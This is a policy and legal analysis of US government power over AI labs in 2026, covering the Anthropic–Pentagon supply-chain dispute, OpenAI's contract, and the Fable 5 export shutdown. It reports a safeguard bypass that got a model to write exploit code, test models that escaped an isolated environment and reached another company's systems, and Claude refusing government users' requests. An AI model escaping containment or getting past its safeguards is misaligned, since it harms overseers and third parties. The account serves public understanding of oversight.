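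It is still unclear why an adviser needs a uniform. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired a national commission on AI as a civilian, and Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law. Miller answered that soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform and that reservists can deploy. An eight-year contract would let the Army call on these reservists in a major war, but their companies would probably be supplying the military then and would need their technology chiefs too.

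The harms critics expect from Detachment 201 are still mostly predictions. Toh and Ayoub warn that the officers' advice could lead the Army to buy more of their companies' technology, even if the officers take no part in contracts. Nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides told Military.com that they strongly supported bringing technologists into uniform. But nearly all criticized how the Army had introduced the unit, and several feared that rival contractors would suspect favoritism. Their comments are good evidence of distrust, but they don't show that anyone steered a contract.

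Critics also worry that close ties will make labs less willing to refuse the military. But Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms even though it had a former acting defense secretary among its advisers and staff with security clearances. One case doesn't rule out subtler pressure, particularly at a lab where former officials run the national security business. The Army could at least help outsiders judge its own unit by publishing each officer's tasks and recusals, with classified details removed.

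## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused terms that would have let the US military use its model Claude for any lawful purpose. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal, and the Pentagon has turned to Anthropic's competitors for classified work.

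### From supplier to ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 they got Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded the company a two-year agreement to expand the use of AI across the department.

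Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its public rules. The military rules permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Both exclusions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

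The dispute began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, officials can buy Americans' location records without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individual people.

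On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize defense orders, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the exclusions.

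Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

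### What the designation forbids

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the differences between them help explain why the courts disagreed.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense law that Congress wrote in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
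| What it protects | The military's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology that federal agencies use |
| Court hearing the challenge | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Designation unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Exclusion lawful (September 25, 2026) |

Under either law, the Pentagon can refuse to buy from a company and bar its own contractors from using that company's products in certain military work. Officials must first find that this is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

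Congress wrote the 2010 law because it feared that foreign suppliers would slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The government usually applies the label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff (2026) called the label's use against Anthropic unprecedented.

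Hegseth's post went much further than either law. Suppose a manufacturer makes both fighter jets and airliners. The Pentagon could use the designation to keep Claude out of the jets' software, but it could not stop the manufacturer from using Claude to answer airlines' questions. The post prohibited both uses. The government later conceded in court that it had no legal basis for such a broad ban, although Hegseth never withdrew it.

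The broader ban was the greatest danger to Anthropic. The company estimated that the measures together would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic had an incentive to exaggerate the damage, but the government offered no evidence against these estimates.

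### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It contested the exclusion under the 2018 law in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, because that law requires challenges to go directly there. It brought its other claims in the federal trial court in San Francisco.

Anthropic won an initial court victory on March 26, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law. The administration then removed the risk labels and took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

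On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war, and promised a quick hearing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness".

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had acted without giving the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, because the law targets covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.

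Much of her ruling concerned the government's evidence. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it himself while negotiating with Anthropic. In the memo, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Government lawyers later dropped that theory and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect.

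Lin, however, rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas found no First Amendment violation, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic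 fit the law's definition of a risk.

The two courts interpreted the same events very differently. Lin examined one case of refused requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking to a military software supplier, questioned Claude's use in the operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

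Lin's account of the government's motives is more convincing. Officials who truly feared sabotage would hardly have told Anthropic, a day after formally designating it, that a new contract was close. She also noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which the NSA and NASA had begun using by about mid-April. An agency could reasonably test Mythos on software while keeping Claude out of weapons, but the government gave her no evidence to explain the difference.

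Her other argument about inconsistency is weaker. She thought threatening to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, since the threat treats Anthropic as essential and the designation treats it as dangerous. But a buyer may fear an unreliable supplier precisely because the product is essential.

Katsas's argument about reliability is stronger. A customer can't read a model's training the way it reads a contract, so it can't be certain what the model will refuse in a crisis. The 2018 law's wording also supports the government, since "any person" includes an American company. Still, the reliability argument would apply to every lab that trains its models to refuse harmful requests, including the Pentagon's other suppliers.

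CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's statements described different threats. Many judges would reply that the words of a law count for more than what legislators said about it.

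On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though, and full-court rehearings are rare.

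By November 20, the court had not ruled and the parties had not settled. Going into December, the Pentagon could therefore use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment protected Anthropic's other business, including with civilian agencies and with defense contractors for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

### The contract OpenAI signed

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It listed three limits on their use: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's exclusions, so it seemed odd that the Pentagon had accepted them from OpenAI while punishing Anthropic.

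The contract language that OpenAI published helps explain this. It permits "all lawful purposes" and defines the limits mostly by reference to existing law and policy. For example, OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But the Pentagon's main policy on these weapons does not prohibit them, and its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" gives officials wide discretion. Anthropic's exclusion would have applied even to autonomous weapons that were legal.

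OpenAI argued that its safeguards would work better than contract terms alone. It would run its models only in the cloud, not on a drone or missile, and would also rely on its classifiers and cleared engineers. It could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Cloud-only use is a constraint because a weapon that loses its connection also loses the model, but a model in a data center could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network. Amodei, whose company OpenAI had just replaced, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

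The surveillance terms drew so much criticism that OpenAI and the Pentagon amended them within days. Sam Altman admitted that rushing out the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The amended terms bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys from companies, which addressed one of Anthropic's main worries. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a further change to the contract.

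The word "intentionally" leaves a gap in the amended terms. An agency that targets foreigners often collects Americans' messages too, and the text doesn't make clear whether analysts could use OpenAI's models to search them. OpenAI said the laws and policies in force at signing would continue to bind the Pentagon even if officials later loosened them, but outsiders can't confirm this without the full contract. It is also unclear who would decide whether the Pentagon had broken the terms.

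On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies to put their technology on secret and top-secret networks for "lawful operational use". The group included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. Anthropic was not included. Some of these companies mainly provide chips or cloud computing, but the agreements gave the Pentagon several sources of advanced models where it had once relied on Claude.

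### Protest by AI employees

Some workers at Google and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic, signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to refuse the two uses Anthropic had refused. More than 300 at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed by the day of Hegseth's deadline. In late April about 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified military work.

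Neither company did what the signers wanted. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so even the larger letter had signatures from only a tiny share of its staff. Researchers who would be hard to replace can still have disproportionate influence. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work for OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people working in AI warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. Lin cited the brief as evidence that the government's actions would chill speech. In the D.C. Circuit, where the Pentagon won, more than a dozen groups filed in support of Anthropic, including retired senior officers and 149 former judges. Only one person, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed in support of the Pentagon.

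### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law, not a vendor, should determine what the armed forces may do. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can prohibit a weapon or refuse to pay for it, but the public has no such control over Amodei. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander using models from five suppliers would have to follow five sets of company rules as well as the law.

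Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception to its exclusions. This poses a practical problem, because an officer facing an incoming missile may not have time for a phone call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond its usage policy, but an exception that depends on the company's approval gives it a say in those cases.

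Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe or wrong. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. This argument is strongest on autonomous weapons, where Anthropic was making a claim about its own product's reliability. A company that knows a part fails under heavy loads should be free to refuse to sell it for a bridge. The Pentagon could test such a claim, and Anthropic could drop the exclusion once Claude became reliable enough.

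Surveillance is a harder case for Anthropic, because its main worry there was that Claude would make monitoring too effective, and that Congress had not updated the law to address this. That is a political judgment, and the Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should make it. But a company doesn't have to help with everything that legislators have failed to prohibit.

The two positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because the Pentagon can insist on its terms, Anthropic can refuse them, and the two can stop doing business. The government's best reason for going further than that is that contractors might still build Claude into military systems after the Pentagon stopped buying it directly. That risk could justify a narrow rule for subcontractors, but not an order telling those contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. By the end, the government's lawyers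 were no longer defending that order.

### What the dispute reveals about bargaining power

Anthropic's head start in classified work did not make the Pentagon change its terms. OpenAI was ready to step in the same day, and others followed by May. A lab can more easily impose conditions when its competitors insist on the same ones, which is why the open letter's signers had urged the companies to stand together.

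The government's greatest leverage over Anthropic was the threat to the company's other sales. Anthropic could have borne the loss of its government contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years, but it feared losing billions from other customers who were afraid of offending the Pentagon. That fear took hold among customers well before any judge could rule, so a smaller lab might have given in before the first hearing.

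But the Pentagon also depended on Anthropic. It allowed itself six months to replace Claude and kept negotiating after it announced the punishment. Mythos then gave Anthropic more leverage, which would last only until another lab caught up. By April 17, senior White House officials were discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with Amodei.

The dispute is much less informative about whether the state should own AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies with the same customer, and they made different choices, so private ownership alone did not determine the result. The government sought Claude without restrictions but never tried to take over Anthropic or direct its research. If the state had owned the lab, officials could have removed the two exclusions with an internal order, possibly without a public argument. Whether that would be better depends on how much one trusts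 officials to use such systems well, and a contract dispute offers little evidence about that.

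## What powers does the US government have over a private lab?

The US government can demand information from a private lab, restrict foreign access to its models, and make it fill defense orders ahead of other customers. Seizing a lab would almost certainly require a new law and a huge payment to its owners. Officials rely mostly on cooperation they call voluntary, but in June 2026 they forced a leading lab to withdraw its newest models within hours.

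### Soft nationalization

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that US officials would gain control over AI labs one measure at a time as security worries grew, a process they called soft nationalization. They listed 13 groups of possible measures, such as monitoring a lab's operations, vetting its staff, limiting its customers and buying its shares. They argued against the common expectation that the government would take over AI in a program like the Manhattan Project, which secretly built the first atomic bombs.

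They reasoned that officials mainly want control over uses of AI that affect national security, and can get it without owning the labs. A takeover would also be very difficult, because several labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion that have built their plans around AI. Critics replied that a government that truly feared superintelligence would consider these obstacles small.

The main powers are listed here from weakest to strongest.

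| Power | Main legal basis | Use on frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding information | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Biden used it from 2023; Trump ended this in 2025 |
| Access before release | Agreements with the labs | In use, with the labs' consent |
| Restricting release or export | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act, Title I | Hegseth threatened Anthropic with one in February 2026 |
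| Seizure | No law that clearly fits | Never |

Cheng and Katzke correctly predicted that the government would use many other tools before taking ownership of labs, but they were less accurate in predicting that its control would escalate steadily. Federal control loosened in 2025, then went in ten days from a voluntary testing plan to a worldwide shutdown of two models. Their prediction is also hard to disprove, because almost anything between ordinary regulation and a takeover counts as soft nationalization.

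### Demanding information

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results and details of their large computing clusters. He relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies about the country's industrial capacity. Critics objected that Congress meant this section for studying whether industry could meet defense needs, not for supervising a product's safety. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in 2024 but hadn't finished them when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

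The revocation left section 705 itself in place. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, proposed using it for a quarterly survey of what each lab's best models can do, including models that only the lab's own staff use. This would fill a real gap, because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models got out and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*

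### Testing models before release

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has voluntary agreements with five developers that let it examine their models but not block the release of one that does badly in testing. The Cairo Review reports that the department took down its announcement of the newest agreements soon after publishing it, and attributes the removal to a debate inside the government about how to handle powerful models without a clear legal framework.

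Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 was meant to provide part of that framework. He had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but backed out hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that officials had proposed 90 days of government access to new models and that the final order cut this to 30.

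*Executive Order 14409* (2026) applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on the agency's classified hacking tests. Coverage therefore depends on a model's hacking ability, not on the size of the company that built it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

A developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Fenwick points out that the total delay could be longer than 30 days, because a public release usually comes after the partners have had access.

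Both the May draft and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing or approval, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some officials, though, had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs before companies can sell them. The final order also protects developers' trade secrets through confidentiality rules.

A classified threshold makes it harder for hackers to learn what the government can detect, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats competing labs alike. The same problem arose in August. Four days after the deadline for designing the voluntary program, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Officials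 could answer much of this criticism by briefing the relevant congressional committees in private and publishing the rules for choosing which companies take part.

### How the government shut down Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, one week after Trump signed the order. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive work. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

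On the night of June 11, Amazon gave officials a report on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had gotten the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes its concern more credible.

The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow bypass that exposed minor, already known flaws.

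On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models remained available. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks, and that users in allied countries lost access with no warning and usually no contractual remedy.

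Anthropic obeyed but objected publicly. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases. It later tested other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the same exploit code.

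These were Anthropic's own tests, and it badly wanted the ban lifted. But if the results are even roughly right, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from foreign hackers. The government's better argument is that on June 12 officials did not yet know whether a broader bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was possible. Such a bypass could have been very dangerous, since Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. That would justify a short pause to investigate, but it doesn't explain why the letter officials sent Anthropic left out the details of the danger, which the company needed to fix it.

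The order also looked like a continuation of the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

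Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reported. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that its testing program did not authorize any requirement for government approval. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

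Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a bypass on four things:

- how much it adds to what attackers can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could discover it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first. A shared scale would let officials and labs discuss the next case quickly, but it would not settle who decides when a score is high enough to justify withdrawing a model.

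The Cairo Review highlights Amazon's role in this. A few cloud companies run most frontier models, so they are well placed to notice misuse and report it to the government. This gives them unusual influence over labs that sometimes compete with them.

### Was the shutdown legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license to export a particular item. The department has regularly sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. It had never before used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model.

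After Bloomberg published the letter, legal writers could examine the authority it cited. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that one cited rule covers military intelligence users from listed countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign national. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

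It is harder to say whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Export law covers sending technology abroad, as well as "deemed exports", which occur when someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national. An engineer who gives a foreign colleague the model weights has probably released technology. An ordinary user of Fable 5 never receives the weights, only answers from Anthropic's computers.

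The government could respond that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that customers run, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover that version.

Rozenshtein suggests a stronger argument, that an answer containing information needed to build a controlled hacking tool could itself be controlled technology. This might justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop those answers.

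In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such use. The government's authority was therefore weakest over ordinary users and strongest over Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the government lifted it.

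Export law was also a poor match for the danger. The letter restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship. The R Street Institute goes further in *The Fable Fiasco*, arguing that export controls work only where the government can track physical goods. That argument is true of models that anyone can download, but less true of Fable 5, which ran on computers that Anthropic could cut off from users the same evening.

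### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help industry supply the Korean War. Three of the law's seven original titles remain. Congress let the other four expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those four had allowed the president to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labor disputes and restrict real estate loans.

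Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a defense contract and fill it before other orders. Willfully refusing is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce, that national defense depends on it, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian buyers. Computing capacity might pass this test during a shortage. The test is harder to apply to a trained model, because a lab can serve more users as long as it has enough chips.

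**Title III** of the Defense Production Act lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production needed for defense. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for work under the act in fiscal year 2027, including work on chemicals, minerals and munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III could help pay for power plants or chip factories, but it doesn't let the president force a lab to take the money.

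**Title VII** contains definitions and several powers, including the surveys that Biden used. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense at the president's invitation, and gives them a legal defense if they are sued under antitrust law. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest using it so that labs can agree not to release models with certain dangerous abilities. Without that defense, competitors who coordinated their release dates could be accused of illegally agreeing to limit competition. The title also allows a reserve of volunteer executives for government service, similar to Detachment 201 but civilian.

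Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and those provisions have lapsed at least twice in the last 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, although they can arguably place orders under existing ones. Section 708 is among the few provisions that never expire. Congress had set the next expiry for September 30, 2026, but Trump was still invoking the act on October 22 to expand petroleum production, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

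A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would narrow Title I by letting the president use priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would be a weak limit on a president willing to declare an emergency over AI.

### Could an order make a lab change its model?

A priority order could probably make a lab provide a model it already sells to the Pentagon before serving other customers. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February, he also wanted the company to supply Claude without its two restrictions. He declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of using the act, so no court had to decide whether the act could require that.

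Lawyers disagree partly because the law and the rules for applying it support different conclusions. The law lets the president require anyone "capable" of performing a contract to accept it, and Anthropic is capable of changing Claude. In 2020 Trump used Title I to direct General Motors, a carmaker, to accept orders for ventilators. This gives some support to the view that the government can order a company to make something new, though General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators.

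But under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could argue that Claude without safeguards is a product it has never sold, and that its restrictions are terms of sale. Anthropic had already given military customers looser terms than the public, which weakens the second argument.

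The answer may depend on how much the lab would have to change:

- **Contract terms:** An order to drop Anthropic's two restrictions would require no engineering, so it is the easiest kind to defend.
- **Safeguards:** A lab can switch off a separate classifier fairly easily. Labs may already give CAISI versions with some or all safeguards removed, which makes it harder to claim that no such version exists. But lending a model to government testers is different from selling it for use in operations.
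- **Retraining:** Teaching a model to stop refusing certain requests takes researchers, computing and new safety tests. An order for this looks much less like moving a customer to the front of the line, and more like directing the lab's research.

Forced retraining also raises a free speech problem, because a lab could argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will say and that the government can't compel it to say something else. Officials would reply that they are buying a tool for military use, not forcing the company to speak to the public. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers, and they often defer to the president in military matters. The government would therefore have a reasonable chance of winning an order about contract terms, but a much weaker case for forced retraining.

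### Seizing a lab

The most important case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman couldn't do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Congress had earlier considered and rejected a power to seize companies in labor disputes.

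Later courts have usually relied on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who seized a lab today would probably be in one of the two weaker positions, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind, and a court might not let the president use it to take over a lab whose model also serves banks and hospitals.

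Congress could pass a new law. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and describes it as an early sign of contingency planning. Even under such a law, the government would have to pay for a lab it took over, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use, which normally means its market value. The cost could be high. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026, more than twice the Pentagon's annual request for all Defense Production Act work.

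Copying a lab's model weights could be a taking, even though it might seem cheaper than buying the company. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets. A lab that kept its own copy could still claim compensation if the government's use destroyed the value of keeping the weights secret.

When a restriction is temporary, courts consider the economic harm, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the kind of action the government took, and they seldom order payment for a short delay. Anthropic would probably have struggled to win compensation for the 18 days of controls on Fable 5. Restrictions are therefore much cheaper for the government than ownership, which supports Cheng and Katzke's prediction. The government also couldn't force a lab's researchers to stay after a seizure, and without them it would own a model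 that competitors might surpass within months.

### Is cooperation with the government voluntary?

The June order contains no penalty for a lab that refuses testing. But labs have their own reasons to take part, since government experts may find dangerous flaws that company staff missed. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years before the Fable 5 dispute.

The US government buys the labs' products, decides what they can export, and issues some of the permits that their data centers and power plants need. RUSI, a London defense research institute, argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the Fable 5 letter was a reminder that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

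On June 30, the day the government lifted its controls, Anthropic promised to expand officials' early access to its models and safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic has long supported government testing and might have offered all this anyway, but that is impossible to know because the government had just shown it could take the company's best product off the market overnight.

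Other labs seem to have drawn conclusions from this. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to advanced models, whether or not a rule requires it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, in Tech Policy Press, calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

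Calling this a licensing system overstates how widely the government has acted, because it has publicly blocked the models of only one company. The term is also too generous, because a proper licensing system has published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal, and labs currently have none of these. Anthropic let officials test Fable 5 before its release but still received an order three days later.

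Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that without such a law, officials will keep stretching other laws to cover these cases. Companies that oppose licensing may still prefer it to sudden restrictions imposed by letter.

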